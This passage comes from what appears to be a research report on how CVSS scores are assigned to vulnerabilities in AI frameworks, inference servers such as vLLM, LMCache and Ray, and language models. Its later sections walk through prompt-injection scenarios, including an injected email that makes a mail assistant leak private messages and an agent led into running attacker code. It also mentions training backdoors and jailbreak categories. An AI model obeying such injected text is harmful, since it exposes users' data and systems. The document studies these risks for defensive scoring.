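Scorers differed more over Keras, another library for building models, whose safe mode should prevent a model file from running code. The flaw CVE-2025-1550 let an attacker bypass safe mode by altering a configuration file inside the model's archive, so it closely resembles the PyTorch flaw. GCVE's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (2025) lists two vectors for it. Google, which issued the CVE record, assumed a local attack by someone with an account who needs a victim's active help, and scored the flaw at 7.3. The NVD assumed that a stranger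 could attack over a network without any help, and scored it at 9.8. NVD's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) includes a notice that the scores do not match.

Part of the gap comes from the different CVSS versions. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-1550* both list a version 3.1 score of 8.2. OpenCVE's vector closely follows Google's answers that the attack is local and easy, and requires an ordinary account and help from a user. Those answers produce an 8.2 only if scope is Changed, which matches Google's view that the attack could also severely harm other systems. The NVD's 9.8 is 1.6 points higher because of its different assumptions. The difference would have been 2.5 points if Google's answers had not included wider damage, which partly offset the more difficult access.

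A related flaw, CVE-2025-9905, affects an older file format. According to GitHub's 2025 advisory, Keras ignores the safe mode setting when it loads such a file and does not warn the user. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9905* shows that the NVD rated the attack as Local and scored the flaw 7.3. The NVD's scores for the two flaws differ by 2.5 points, although both let a malicious Keras model run code despite safe mode.

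| Flaw | Scorer | CVSS version | Attack vector | Privileges required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | GitHub | 4.0 | Network | None | 9.3 |
| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | NVD, as IBM reports it | 3.1 | Network | None | 9.8 |
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | Google | 4.0 | Local | Low | 7.3 |
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | NVD | 3.1 | Network | None | 9.8 |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | GitHub | 4.0 | Local | None | 8.7 |
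| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | NVD | 3.1 | Local | Low | 7.3 |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | Red Hat | 3.1 | Local | None | 8.6 |

Scorers also disagree about the privileges metric. Google's vector for the first Keras flaw and GitHub's for the second are identical except that Google assumes the attacker needs an ordinary account and GitHub assumes the attacker needs none. This difference alone raises the score from 7.3 to 8.7. GitHub's choice seems better, because someone who publishes a malicious model and waits for people to download it does not need an account on their machines. FIRST also chose no privileges when it scored an attack on Adobe Acrobat through a malicious PDF file. It rated the attack as local and requiring user interaction, which gave a score of 7.8 in CVSS version 3.1.

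#### Local or Network

FIRST's guidance supports both Local and Network as the attack vector, so these scorers were not simply careless. In sections 3.5 and 3.12 of the version 4.0 user guide, FIRST treats an attack through a malicious document as Local, even if the document arrived by email, because the program that opens it does not listen to the network. The attack would work equally well from a USB stick. The library rule in section 3.9 supports Network instead. Both rules can apply to a model file, which is a document that someone can download and open and also data that a program passes to a library.

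The two pieces of advice are compatible if the scorer first decides what kind of program loads the file. If a person downloads the model and opens it, the attack vector is Local and the attack needs the person's help. If a service accepts the file over a network and loads it automatically, the attack vector is Network and the attack needs nobody's help. For a flaw as serious as PyTorch's, the choice has this effect:

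| Program that loads the model | Attack vector | User interaction | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service that loads uploaded models automatically | Network | None | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Tool in which a person opens a downloaded model | Local | Required in 3.1, Active in 4.0 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

On this reading, a scorer should choose the two metrics together. Cybersecurity Help combines a network attack with active help from a user, which is hard to reconcile with FIRST's advice if the user simply opens a downloaded file. The combination could make sense for an online service where a user has to select the attacker's model before the service loads it.

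For the library's own CVE record, the network service is probably the better assumption. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting and Keras's safe mode exist so that people can load files they do not fully trust. A developer who wanted to accept models from the public would have had good reason to turn them on, and PyTorch's documentation encouraged developers to trust its setting. The argument is weaker for a loading function that the documentation describes as unsafe for untrusted files, because a developer who exposed it to the public would be ignoring a warning.

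FIRST does not limit a library's base score to typical use, which weakens the main argument for Local, that most people who load a model probably downloaded it themselves. CISA's assessments show how easily assumptions about use can differ between similar flaws. It judged that attackers could automate the PyTorch attack but not the Keras one, which makes sense if a service loads the PyTorch file and a person loads the Keras file, but nothing in the descriptions of the two flaws requires that difference.

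Product makers should replace the library scorer's assumption, whichever it is, with facts about their own product. IBM lists the PyTorch flaw in a bulletin for watsonx Code Assistant On Prem, a coding assistant that customers run on their own machines, and gives the NVD's score of 9.8. That score is right for the product only if strangers can make the product load a model file. If only administrators can do so over a network, the score is 7.2 with the same impacts.

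### How often framework flaws reach applications

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu and colleagues tested whether flaws like LLMMathChain's affect real applications. Remote code execution (RCE) means that an attacker can run code on somebody else's machine. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) summarises their early results. They found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, of which 12 allowed RCE and one let an attacker read and write arbitrary files. Of the 51 applications they tested, 17 were vulnerable.

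| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| Attacker could run code on the application's server | 16 |
| Attacker could insert commands into database queries (SQL injection) | 1 |
| No vulnerability found | 34 |
| Total tested | 51 |

The attackers in these tests used prompt injection, so the results are direct evidence on whether to treat a model's output as hostile. They show that the network attacker in the LLMMathChain vector is realistic, because researchers repeatedly found that developers had built applications in which an outsider could type a request and end up running code on the server.

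The share of vulnerable applications among all LLM applications was probably lower than a third. Researchers who want to study this type of flaw have good reason to choose applications that let a model run code, which many chatbots don't do. Even in this group, two thirds of the applications withstood the tests. An application can avoid a framework's flaw if it never calls the faulty function, runs the model's code in an isolated environment or checks the code first.

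The findings are also three years old. Developers now let models run code and use tools much more often, which gives attackers more opportunities. But maintainers have fixed the early flaws, and developers have had time to learn that they should isolate model-written code. It is hard to say which change has had the greater effect.

For model files, the available evidence comes from companies that checked their own products. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434* says that the PyTorch flaw affects none of the products the company currently supports, while IBM found an affected product. For the Keras flaw CVE-2025-1550, GCVE reports that Red Hat lists six product entries as unaffected and Microsoft lists one as affected, with a fix available. These checks cover few companies and do not show how many of the affected products accept models from strangers.

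The assumption that templates are hostile has the least evidence behind it. LangChain's maintainers say that most applications are safe, and their 2026 advisory adds that the conditions for serious harm seldom occur together. Researchers could count the projects in public code that pass a user's text to LangChain as a template, then check which of those also pass complex objects. Until someone does, the High confidentiality impact in the 8.3 vector rests on the scorer's judgement that at least some developers have built such an application.

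## When the dangerous setup is optional or unsupported

Many flaws in inference servers are dangerous only if an operator has turned on an optional feature or opened a port to other machines. CVSS scorers assume the vulnerable configuration, so neither condition has to lower the base score, and a flaw can score close to 10 even if most installations are safe from it.

Such high scores are common because an inference server often consists of several processes, and the ports they use to exchange data often require no login. The developers expected only their own processes to connect. Once a scorer assumes that outsiders can reach such a port, the attack needs no account, no preparation and no help from a victim. If the attacker can also run code, all three impacts are usually High, which makes the CVSS 3.1 score at least 9.8.

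Sometimes a flaw depends on which model the operator serves. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports a flaw that lets an unauthenticated attacker exhaust a vLLM server's memory through Nemotron-VL, a family of models that handle both images and text. Operators who serve only other models are presumably unaffected.

### LMCache's shared cache server

LMCache is open-source software that speeds up inference servers such as vLLM by storing intermediate results for reuse. It can run inside a vLLM process or, in multiprocess mode, as a separate server that several processes share. The shared server accepted messages without a login and decoded one type with pickle, a Python format that can carry code and run it during decoding. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that an attacker could therefore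 run commands on the server with a single network message.

An attacker on another machine can use this flaw, CVE-2026-105192, only if the operator runs LMCache in multiprocess mode and has the server listen on an address that other machines can reach. A copy of LMCache inside a single vLLM process does not open the port. By default, the server listens on localhost, which only programs on the same machine can reach.

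The security company JFrog, which found the flaw, scored it at 9.8. According to The Hacker News, JFrog said this score applies to a server with a reachable address. If JFrog had assumed the default address and an attacker with an ordinary account on the machine, the score would have been 7.8.

JFrog's assumption seems reasonable, mainly because LMCache's maintainers encouraged the setup. Operators who share a cache between machines need a reachable address. The project's example for Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines, also made the server listen on every network interface. Anyone who copied the example met the second condition, perhaps without noticing. The official container images ran LMCache as root, the account with full administrative rights, so JFrog did not have to guess about privileges.

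According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), the maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.5.6 in October 2026 by replacing pickle with a safer format. They also made the example deployments listen only on localhost and stopped running the containers as root. These two changes make it harder to justify the same worst case for a future flaw.

LMCache's documentation is still inconsistent, however. The *Deployment Guide* now tells Kubernetes users that other machines cannot reach the port, and the *Configuration Reference* gives localhost as the default address and notes that authentication is off unless the operator sets a key. But LMCache's quick-start command for the same server still starts it listening on every interface, with no key set. Although the command does not bring back the pickle flaw, someone scoring a future flaw could cite it as evidence that operators will expose the server.

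A related flaw shows how little the default setting affects a base score. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists CVE-2026-107206, a flaw in a management server that multiprocess mode exposed on all interfaces by default. Strangers could read credentials from the server and delete cached data. The flaw's CVSS 3.1 ratings for access match JFrog's. With scope unchanged, it scores 9.4 because the loss of integrity is only Low, which puts it below the earlier flaw even though it requires fewer choices by the operator.

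### vLLM's Mooncake integration

vLLM has an optional integration with Mooncake, a system that moves cached data between machines. CVE-2025-32444, another pickle flaw, affects only installations that use Mooncake, according to MITRE's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025). Unlike LMCache, the integration listened on every network interface as soon as an operator turned it on.

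| | LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | vLLM, CVE-2025-32444 |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator must do | Run multiprocess mode and choose an address that other machines can reach | Turn on the Mooncake integration |
| Default setting | The server listens only on its own machine | vLLM does not use Mooncake, but the integration listens on every interface once it is on |
| Vector | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N for access, with unchanged scope and all three impacts High | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N for access, with changed scope and all three impacts High |
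| Score | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Stated assumption | The server has a reachable address | None, although the record says which installations are safe |

The two vectors differ only in scope, and scorers disagree about that too. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) lists a vector with unchanged scope for the Mooncake flaw, which gives a score of 9.8. The record gives no reason to treat the damage as crossing a security boundary.

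Six weeks earlier, vLLM's maintainers had disclosed another flaw in the same integration that also let attackers run code through pickle. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) lists it at 9.0. Under its vector, the attacker needs an ordinary account and an Adjacent position, which usually means being on the same local network. The attacker in the later vector can be anywhere on the internet and needs no account. The later record's remark about listening on all interfaces may explain the change in position, but not why the attacker no longer needs an account.

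Version 4.0 can give equally high scores to flaws in optional features. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* scores a flaw in LMDeploy, another inference server, at 9.3. The flaw is in disaggregated serving, in which separate servers handle different stages of a request. VulnCheck still rated Attack Requirements as None, which fits using that metric only for obstacles that remain once the feature is on.

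### Ray and the trusted network

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads machine-learning work over many computers. Users send it programs, called jobs, and Ray runs them on the cluster. CVE-2023-48022 concerns versions that accepted jobs without a login, so anyone who could reach the job interface could run code. This is harder to call a flaw than LMCache's unsafe decoding because the interface is meant to run other people's code.

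Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, responded in November 2023 to five reported vulnerabilities, including the missing login. *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) called them "bugs rather than vulnerabilities" and said the company had already fixed the other four. According to a summary by Plushcap, Anyscale did not consider the missing login even a bug, because Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster, but it planned to add authentication as an extra layer of defence. On this view, the operator decides who may enter the network and everyone inside may run code, so an attacker who sends a job from inside gains no access that Ray was meant to prevent.

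GCVE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still has a "disputed" tag. Its description includes Anyscale's position that Ray's documentation rules out use beyond "a strictly controlled network environment". According to the description, operators can require a token, a kind of password, from version 2.52.0 onward. Despite the dispute, the NVD and CISA both score the flaw 9.8, with the same vector that JFrog used for LMCache. Distributors do not all share Anyscale's view, since GCVE shows that Red Hat lists eight product entries as fixed and 46 as unaffected.

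Attackers had already found clusters outside any trusted network. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* dates the first attacks to September 2023, two months before the record appeared. It reports hundreds of compromised clusters, each with hundreds or thousands of servers, in a campaign called ShadowRay. Lumelsky and Elbaz's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) describes a second campaign, which their company, Oligo Security, identified in November 2025. The attackers made clusters part of a self-spreading botnet (a network of hijacked machines).

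eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes Oligo's estimate that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. These are reachable servers, not victims, and the figure does not show how many would accept a stranger's job. Attempts have continued since then, though perhaps at a low level. GCVE reports 19 connections on 27 October 2026 to decoy machines that the Shadowserver Foundation monitors.

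CISA's assessment of the flaw dates from March 2024 and still lists only proof-of-concept exploitation. In late October 2026, the flaw was also missing from the agency's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A security team that relied on CISA alone could therefore miss the attacks, even though CISA scored the flaw at 9.8.

CISA reacted very differently to CVE-2025-62593, a newer Ray flaw that scores 9.4 under CVSS 4.0. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that in August 2026 CISA confirmed attacks and gave federal agencies three days to fix the flaw. A developer who runs Ray on a laptop can trigger the attack by visiting a malicious website, which uses the browser to reach the local copy of Ray. Ray had a check meant to block browser requests, but requests from Firefox and Safari could get past it.

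This weakens the argument that Ray is safe inside a trusted network. Even if the developer kept Ray off the internet, as Anyscale advises, an outsider could still get in through the browser. Anyscale did fix this flaw in version 2.52.0.

### PyTorch's tools for distributed computing

PyTorch's distributed features let machines share the work of training or running a model. CVE-2024-5480, published in June 2024 with a score of 10.0, concerned a feature that lets one machine call functions on another. According to the CVE, PyTorch did not check which function was being called. However, PyTorch's security policy says the distributed features are meant only for internal communication and warns that anyone who can reach them can run code.

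The organisation that issued the record appears to have since withdrawn it. If so, PyTorch's maintainers got a better outcome than Anyscale did on rather similar facts, because a withdrawn record no longer counts as a vulnerability, while a disputed one keeps its score.

A design can still endanger software built on it after a record is withdrawn, as a later flaw in vLLM shows. CVE-2025-47277 affects PyNcclPipe, an optional way of passing cached data between machines. vLLM's documentation told operators to keep this traffic on a secured network, and they could specify a private address for it. But according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, the PyTorch component that vLLM used for the connection listened on every interface, whatever address the operator had given. After receiving a private report, PyTorch's maintainers decided that this behaviour was intentional. vLLM's maintainers then added a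 workaround that makes the component use the private address.

OSV lists this flaw at 9.8, although it affects only people who use PyNcclPipe with vLLM's older V0 engine. Red Hat rated it Moderate. *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* explains that Red Hat's products do not enable vLLM on multiple machines by default. It also attributes vLLM's reliance on isolated networks to the security philosophy that vLLM partly inherited from PyTorch.

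### Whether a warning makes exposure unreasonable

Ray's maintainers have a respectable case under FIRST's version 3.1 guide, which treats a setting as unreasonable if the vendor says nobody should use it. All software has to treat some users as trusted. For example, a remote server management tool will run any command from an administrator, and nobody calls that a vulnerability. If scorers ignored all of maintainers' limits on how their software should be used, they could give a score of 9.8 to any program that runs commands without a password, even one designed for an isolated laboratory network.

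A warning is only useful, though, if operators can follow it. PyNcclPipe's users could pick a private address, as the documentation suggested, and still have an open port. LMCache's maintainers chose a safe default and then published examples that overrode it. A careful operator could have ended up with an exposed deployment in either case, so it would be odd to call that deployment unreasonable.

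Ray is harder to score because its documentation was clear, and the answer depends on the version of CVSS. Version 4.0 bases the reasonable worst case on what an experienced analyst could foresee, and by 2025 any such analyst would have foreseen exposed Ray clusters. There was less evidence in November 2023, but attackers had already been breaking in for two months. The NVD's score of 9.8 therefore fits the version 4.0 definition better than the version 3.1 guidance under which the agency issued it.

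Observed exposure does not always justify assuming the dangerous setup, because if enough people install a program, researchers will eventually find someone making almost any mistake with it. The share of installations exposed is more informative than the count, but there seems to be no reliable figure for the total number of Ray clusters. For LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an application's requests to different models, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that nearly one in ten of about 3,000 internet-facing installations scanned accepted a default master key or required no authentication. That is common enough for a scorer to expect. But the scan could not include installations behind a firewall, so the share among all LiteLLM users may be much lower.

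A scorer could also respect the warning and still give Ray a high score. Changing the attack vector from Network to Adjacent would place the attacker inside the network that Anyscale recommends and lower the score from 9.8 to 8.8. Anyscale could object that everyone inside is allowed to run code, so there is no flaw to score. That objection holds for a network built only for the cluster, but it is much less convincing for an office network, where an infected laptop or a visitor's phone might also reach Ray.

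Enough Ray clusters are now exposed to justify assuming a network attacker when scoring the flaw. The stated assumption should include the maintainers' warning against exposing clusters, which takes only one sentence: "Scored for a cluster that strangers can reach, which the maintainers advise against." An operator with an isolated cluster would then know that the 9.8 score does not describe their setup.

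### The Common Misuse Scoring System

NIST considered this kind of problem more than a decade before the Ray dispute. In *The Common Misuse Scoring System*, LeMay, Scarfone and Mell (2012) proposed a variant of CVSS for features that work as designed but can be abused by attackers. They distinguished this misuse from coding errors and poor security settings. In their account, misuse becomes possible when a feature's designers trust someone or something that turns out to be untrustworthy.

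One example is the protocol that computers on a local network use to find one another. It requires each computer to accept announcements about which machine has which address, so an attacker can announce a false address and receive traffic meant for someone else. The programmers made no mistake, because they implemented the protocol as specified.

The system's base metrics closely follow those of CVSS version 2 and cover how an attacker gets access and what damage results. Separate metrics cover how commonly attackers exploit the misuse and how well the available countermeasures work. An organisation can then add local information, including how many of its systems are vulnerable.

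Ray's job interface fits this approach well. Anyscale says the interface works as designed, and the system is meant for features that do. The base score would probably still be high. The two ShadowRay campaigns would raise the rating for exploitation, while advice to isolate the cluster would count as a countermeasure. Evidence of exposure could change the overall score without anyone deciding again whether the feature is a vulnerability. The system suits LMCache less well, because decoding strangers' messages with pickle was a mistake that the maintainers could correct without removing the feature.

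The Common Misuse Scoring System moves only part of the disagreement out of the base score, because the scorer would still have to decide whether the attacker can reach the feature from the internet. It does not seem to have come into general use, and the scores in Ray's CVE record are all CVSS scores.

### vLLM's treatment of unusual setups

Maintainers can also decide how much an uncommon setup should matter. Under vLLM's *Security Policy*, the vulnerability team considers "common defaults, and use cases" when rating a flaw. Remote code execution that needs no privileges or help from a user is normally Critical, which corresponds to CVSS scores of 9.0 and above. If the attack works only in an advanced deployment mode, such as one that uses several machines, the flaw is rated High, typically with a score between 7.0 and 8.9.

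Rating a multi-machine flaw High instead of Critical makes little difference to how vLLM's maintainers repair it. They develop fixes for both Critical and High flaws in private and coordinate with selected organisations before publishing them, so the lower rating doesn't give attackers an early look at the fix. They work on Moderate and Low flaws in public.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) scores a vLLM flaw at 8.0, which fits the policy. The flaw lets attackers run code on clusters that split a model across several machines. According to the advisory, it affects only the V0 engine, which has been off by default since version 0.8.0, and the maintainers do not expect this way of splitting a model to be common. This is one of the clearest descriptions of a precondition in these advisories.

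The Mooncake and PyNcclPipe flaws also concern optional features for passing data between machines, but they score 10.0 and 9.8, which does not fit the policy. The maintainers may have written the policy after scoring those flaws, or may have considered the open network interfaces serious enough to outweigh the unusual setup.

The score is only 8.0 because the vector specifies an attacker on an adjacent network with an ordinary account, not because the setup is rare. With a network attacker and no account, the same flaw would score 9.8. The 8.0 is correct if every vulnerable cluster keeps outsiders away. If the scorer chose those values to make the number match the policy, the vector understates the risk to the few operators whose clusters are open to the internet. A separate severity label, such as Red Hat's Moderate for the PyNcclPipe flaw, can account for an uncommon setup without misdescribing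 the attack.

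## Why a weakness in the base model has no natural CVSS score

A bug in a library usually has a fixed technical effect. Heartbleed, for example, exposes a server's memory no matter which program uses OpenSSL. A weakness in a base model changes the text the model produces, and text does no harm until a person or a program acts on it. The clearest example is susceptibility to prompt injection, which all widely used language models seem to have to some degree. The damage an injection causes depends almost entirely on what the application lets the model see and do.

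### One weakness in three applications

Suppose three companies build applications on the same model, and each application automatically processes text from strangers. One summarises public comments for a website and has no tools. Another is a mail assistant that reads a user's private messages and can send replies. The third is a support agent that runs code on the company's server. In each case a stranger can attack easily over a network, without an account or any action by a user, so all three CVSS vectors begin with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N.

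An injected comment can distort the summary, which is a Low loss of integrity. An injected email can make the assistant send private messages to the attacker, a High loss of confidentiality, and also send unwanted replies, which is at least a Low loss of integrity. An attacker who controls the support agent can run code, so all three impacts are High. The CVSS 3.1 formula then gives these scores:

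| Application | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Score, scope unchanged | Score, scope changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser without tools | None | Low | None | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Mail assistant | High | Low | None | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Agent that runs code | High | High | High | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Small design choices can change an application's score. If the mail assistant can show its answers only to the mailbox owner, the attacker cannot receive the messages, and the score drops to the summariser's. An agent that runs its code in an isolated environment, with no secrets and no network connection, might also score far below 9.8.

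Under the reasonable worst-case rule, someone who has to publish one score for the model itself would assume it is deployed as an agent that can run code. Developers now routinely deploy models this way, so an experienced analyst could hardly call that assumption implausible. The base score is then 9.8 or 10.0.

The same reasoning gives the same score to every weakness that lets an attacker steer the model's output. A tendency to follow text hidden in images would score 9.8, and so would a backdoor planted during training. A model that follows half of all injected instructions would score the same as one that follows one in a thousand, so the scores would not help a company choose between them. Only weaknesses that don't let an attacker steer the output would score differently, such as one that only reveals training data, which would score 7.5.

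FIRST's rule that only confidently achievable outcomes count does not solve this. Applied strictly to a model, it counts only wrong text, which scores 5.3 or 7.5 depending on whether the integrity loss is Low or High. Prompt injection weaknesses would then all cluster at that lower score, which would also badly understate the danger to the agent.

### Attacks that only sometimes work

A prompt injection may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, because a model's output is usually partly random and sensitive to small changes in the surrounding text. CVSS has no metric for success rate. The closest metric, attack complexity, has only two values, Low and High. Changing it from Low to High lowers the agent's score from 9.8 to 8.1, and that single step would have to represent the whole range from attacks that nearly always work to attacks that almost never do.

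It is also unclear which value is correct. A model's training to resist injections could count as a built-in defence, which would make the complexity High in version 4.0. CISA chose Low for LangChain's LLMMathChain, and the arithmetic of repeated attempts supports that choice. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

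```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a more than 99 per cent chance in 500. These figures overstate the chances of an attacker who just resends the same message, because real attempts are not fully independent and a trick that fails once will probably fail again. Still, a stranger who can email an assistant 500 times unnoticed is much more likely to succeed than one whose malicious document a victim will open only once. The number of attempts depends on the application, so even the difficulty of the attack depends on more than the model.

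### No patch to install

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw, has an entry for prompt injection. According to the entry, which CIRCL's *CWE 1427* reproduces, a model often cannot tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones. A developer can train a new version to resist more attacks, and an application can filter its input, but neither removes the weakness.

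A missing patch does not affect the base score. Version 3.1 has an optional metric for the status of a fix, but an official fix only lowers a 9.8 to 9.4, and FIRST dropped the metric in version 4.0. Neither version lets scorers record that a new model follows injected instructions a tenth as often as the old one.

The lack of a patch matters more to security teams that use the score to decide what to fix first. For prompt injection, the most effective response is usually to change the application, for example by removing the mail assistant's ability to send messages or requiring a person to approve each one. Teams cannot tell from the model's score which applications need that change.

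### The model as the vulnerable system or as a route

The two score columns in the table above reflect different views of where the vulnerable system ends. A scorer who thinks the model is the vulnerable system would treat the stolen mail as damage to something else and choose changed scope, for a score of 9.3. If the vulnerable system is the whole mail assistant, the mailbox is part of it, so scope is unchanged and the score is 8.2. A scorer could also argue that the model behaved as models normally do and the application was wrong to trust it, in which case the model has no score.

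Version 3.1 draws the boundary around a security authority, meaning whatever defines and enforces access to a set of resources. This favours scoring the application rather than the model, because a model does not normally enforce access to anything. The surrounding software decides which messages the model can read and which of its commands to carry out. In version 4.0, the scorer still has to choose where to draw the boundary, but the separate impact metrics make that choice visible in the vector string.

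### Combining a prompt injection with a framework bug

Attackers often use one flaw to reach another. Under FIRST's user guides, the scorer rates such a chain by combining the exploitability metrics of the flaw that lets the attacker in with the impact metrics of the flaw that does the damage. FIRST offers this as guidance, not as a formal metric, and asks analysts to list the separate flaws and their scores alongside the combined score.

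Suppose a developer has a coding agent on their laptop. If the developer asks the agent to read a malicious web page, the page can make it write misleading text. The agent's framework also has a bug that makes it run commands hidden in the text it passes to a local tool. On its own, the bug is useful only to someone who already has an ordinary account on the laptop.

| What the scorer rates | Exploitability | Impact | CVSS 3.1 score |
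|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection alone | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | C:N/I:L/A:N | 4.3 |
| Framework bug alone | AV:L/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N | C:H/I:H/A:H | 7.8 |
| Prompt injection that triggers the bug | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | C:H/I:H/A:H | 8.8 |

The 8.8 score applies to the injection and the framework bug combined, not to the model alone. Once the maintainers fix the framework, the injection's score returns to 4.3. Chaining is useful for LLM applications mainly because it ties the serious damage to a bug that somebody can repair.

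However, scorers can easily apply chaining twice by mistake. The 9.8 for LLMMathChain already assumes that an attacker gets in through prompt injection, so combining it with a separate injection score would add nothing. The example above works only because the scorer rated the framework bug as a local attack. A scorer who had assumed that the model's output was hostile would probably have given the bug 8.8 by itself.

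The method also requires a second flaw, and often there isn't one. The support agent's developers designed it to run code, so no second flaw accounts for the High impacts. The scorer must either attribute them to the injection, which gives 9.8 again, or leave them out.

CVE records don't have a good way to show such combinations either. At a July 2026 forum on using AI to find software flaws, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that CVE information should better capture how attackers combine vulnerabilities (CVE Program, 2026). The forum wasn't about flaws in models, but the same gap affects them too.

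### What happens when researchers score attacks on models

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) is the largest attempt to apply existing scoring systems to attacks on language models. It scores 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, with CVSS and three other systems. DREAD rates five aspects of an attack, such as damage and reproducibility, out of ten. The OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact and includes business harm such as damage to reputation. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to assign a priority instead of a number.

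GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI did the initial scoring. The researchers averaged the three answers for each metric, rounded the result and checked the reasoning themselves.

They concluded that the answers varied too little to distinguish the attacks. In DREAD, the standard deviation of the damage ratings was less than 10 per cent of the mean within five of the seven attack types. In CVSS, the attack vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and none of the published vector strings includes any loss of availability. Attack complexity was the only CVSS metric they found reasonably informative.

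The final CVSS scores varied more than this conclusion suggests.

| Attack type | What the attacker does | Published CVSS scores |
|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak | Gets past safeguards with knowledge of the model's internals | 6.9 to 8.5 |
| Black-box jailbreak | Gets past safeguards by sending prompts | 5.4 to 8.2 |
| Prompt injection | Plants instructions in the model's input | 5.9 to 9.3 |
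| Evasion | Alters input slightly to cause a wrong answer | 5.9 or 7.5 |
| Extraction | Recovers training data or other hidden information | 6.8 or 8.6 |
| Inference | Finds out whether certain data was in the training set | 6.8 or 8.6 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Corrupts the model or the data it relies on | 5.3 to 9.3 |

Some of these scores do not match their vectors. The paper gives four white-box jailbreaks the same vector but scores three at 7.5 and one at 7.1; the formula gives 7.5. Three black-box jailbreaks are scored too high. Two listed at 7.2 should be 5.8, and one listed at 5.4 should be 3.7. With those corrections, the 56 scores run from 3.7 (Low) to 9.3 (Critical).

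The evidence of compression is stronger within individual attack types. All 16 extraction and inference attacks have one of two CVSS vectors, which differ only in attack complexity. An attack that recovers people's personal details from the training data can therefore get the same 8.6 as one that only shows whether a document was in that data. But attacks of one type are similar by definition. Every extraction attack harms confidentiality, so uniform ratings among them do not prove that the metric is faulty.

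The spread in prompt injection scores is hard to interpret for a different reason. The raters worked mostly from research papers that describe techniques, not from a particular product, so they had to imagine much of the deployment. The injection that scored 9.3 differs from one that scored 5.9 in scope, attack complexity and user interaction, all of which can depend on the application. Mansour Bahar and Wazan list missing context about the target as one reason the existing systems work poorly. They also suggest adding success rates, but acknowledge that these are hard to measure.

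#### Language models as raters

The researchers used AI to score 56 attacks under four scoring systems because they thought doing it by hand could take experts months or years. To test the method, they had the AI systems score nine older CVEs that already had official ratings. Seven of the nine CVSS vectors matched the official ones exactly.

That result looks better than it is. The nine flaws date from 2014 to 2019, so the AI systems may have seen the official ratings in training. In one of the two mismatches, CVE-2019-9042, the official vector requires High privileges and the AI vector requires none, which raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes in technology since the original ratings, but that does not explain why an attack would stop needing an administrator's account.

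The AI systems also made basic errors on the 56 attacks. Llama marked user interaction as Required because the attacker interacts with the model, but the metric covers only interaction by people other than the attacker. GPT-4o first rated white-box jailbreaks as affecting only confidentiality, then changed its answer after the researchers asked a leading question about integrity. When it gave two attacks identical scores under the OWASP system, the researchers asked for distinct evaluations, and it produced slightly different numbers. Some of the variation in the results may therefore reflect the questioning rather than the attacks. Newer AI systems would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they would still have to guess how the model is deployed.

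#### Scoring whole attack paths

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) tried to supply the missing context in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*. They modelled a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, has access to health records and calls outside tools. They then mapped the paths an attacker could take to manipulate medical advice, steal records or block access to them.

For each step on a path, Nagaraja and Bahsi found a comparable CVE and borrowed its exploitability metrics. They used the easiest step where the attacker has several alternatives, and the hardest where the attacker must complete several steps. They added the impact once, at the end of the path, according to the attacker's goal. This differs from FIRST's chaining rule, which takes exploitability from the flaw that lets the attacker in, even if the next step is harder. For the coding agent above, Nagaraja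 and Bahsi's method would give 7.8 instead of 8.8, because it keeps the framework bug's normal requirement for local access. FIRST's rule seems more suitable there, since the injection gives the attacker that access.

Many of the healthcare paths scored about 7.5, including prompt injection and attacks on the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their decision to concentrate on easy network attacks and give each goal one High impact and no others. An attack with those ratings always scores 7.5, so the clustering alone is weak evidence about CVSS.

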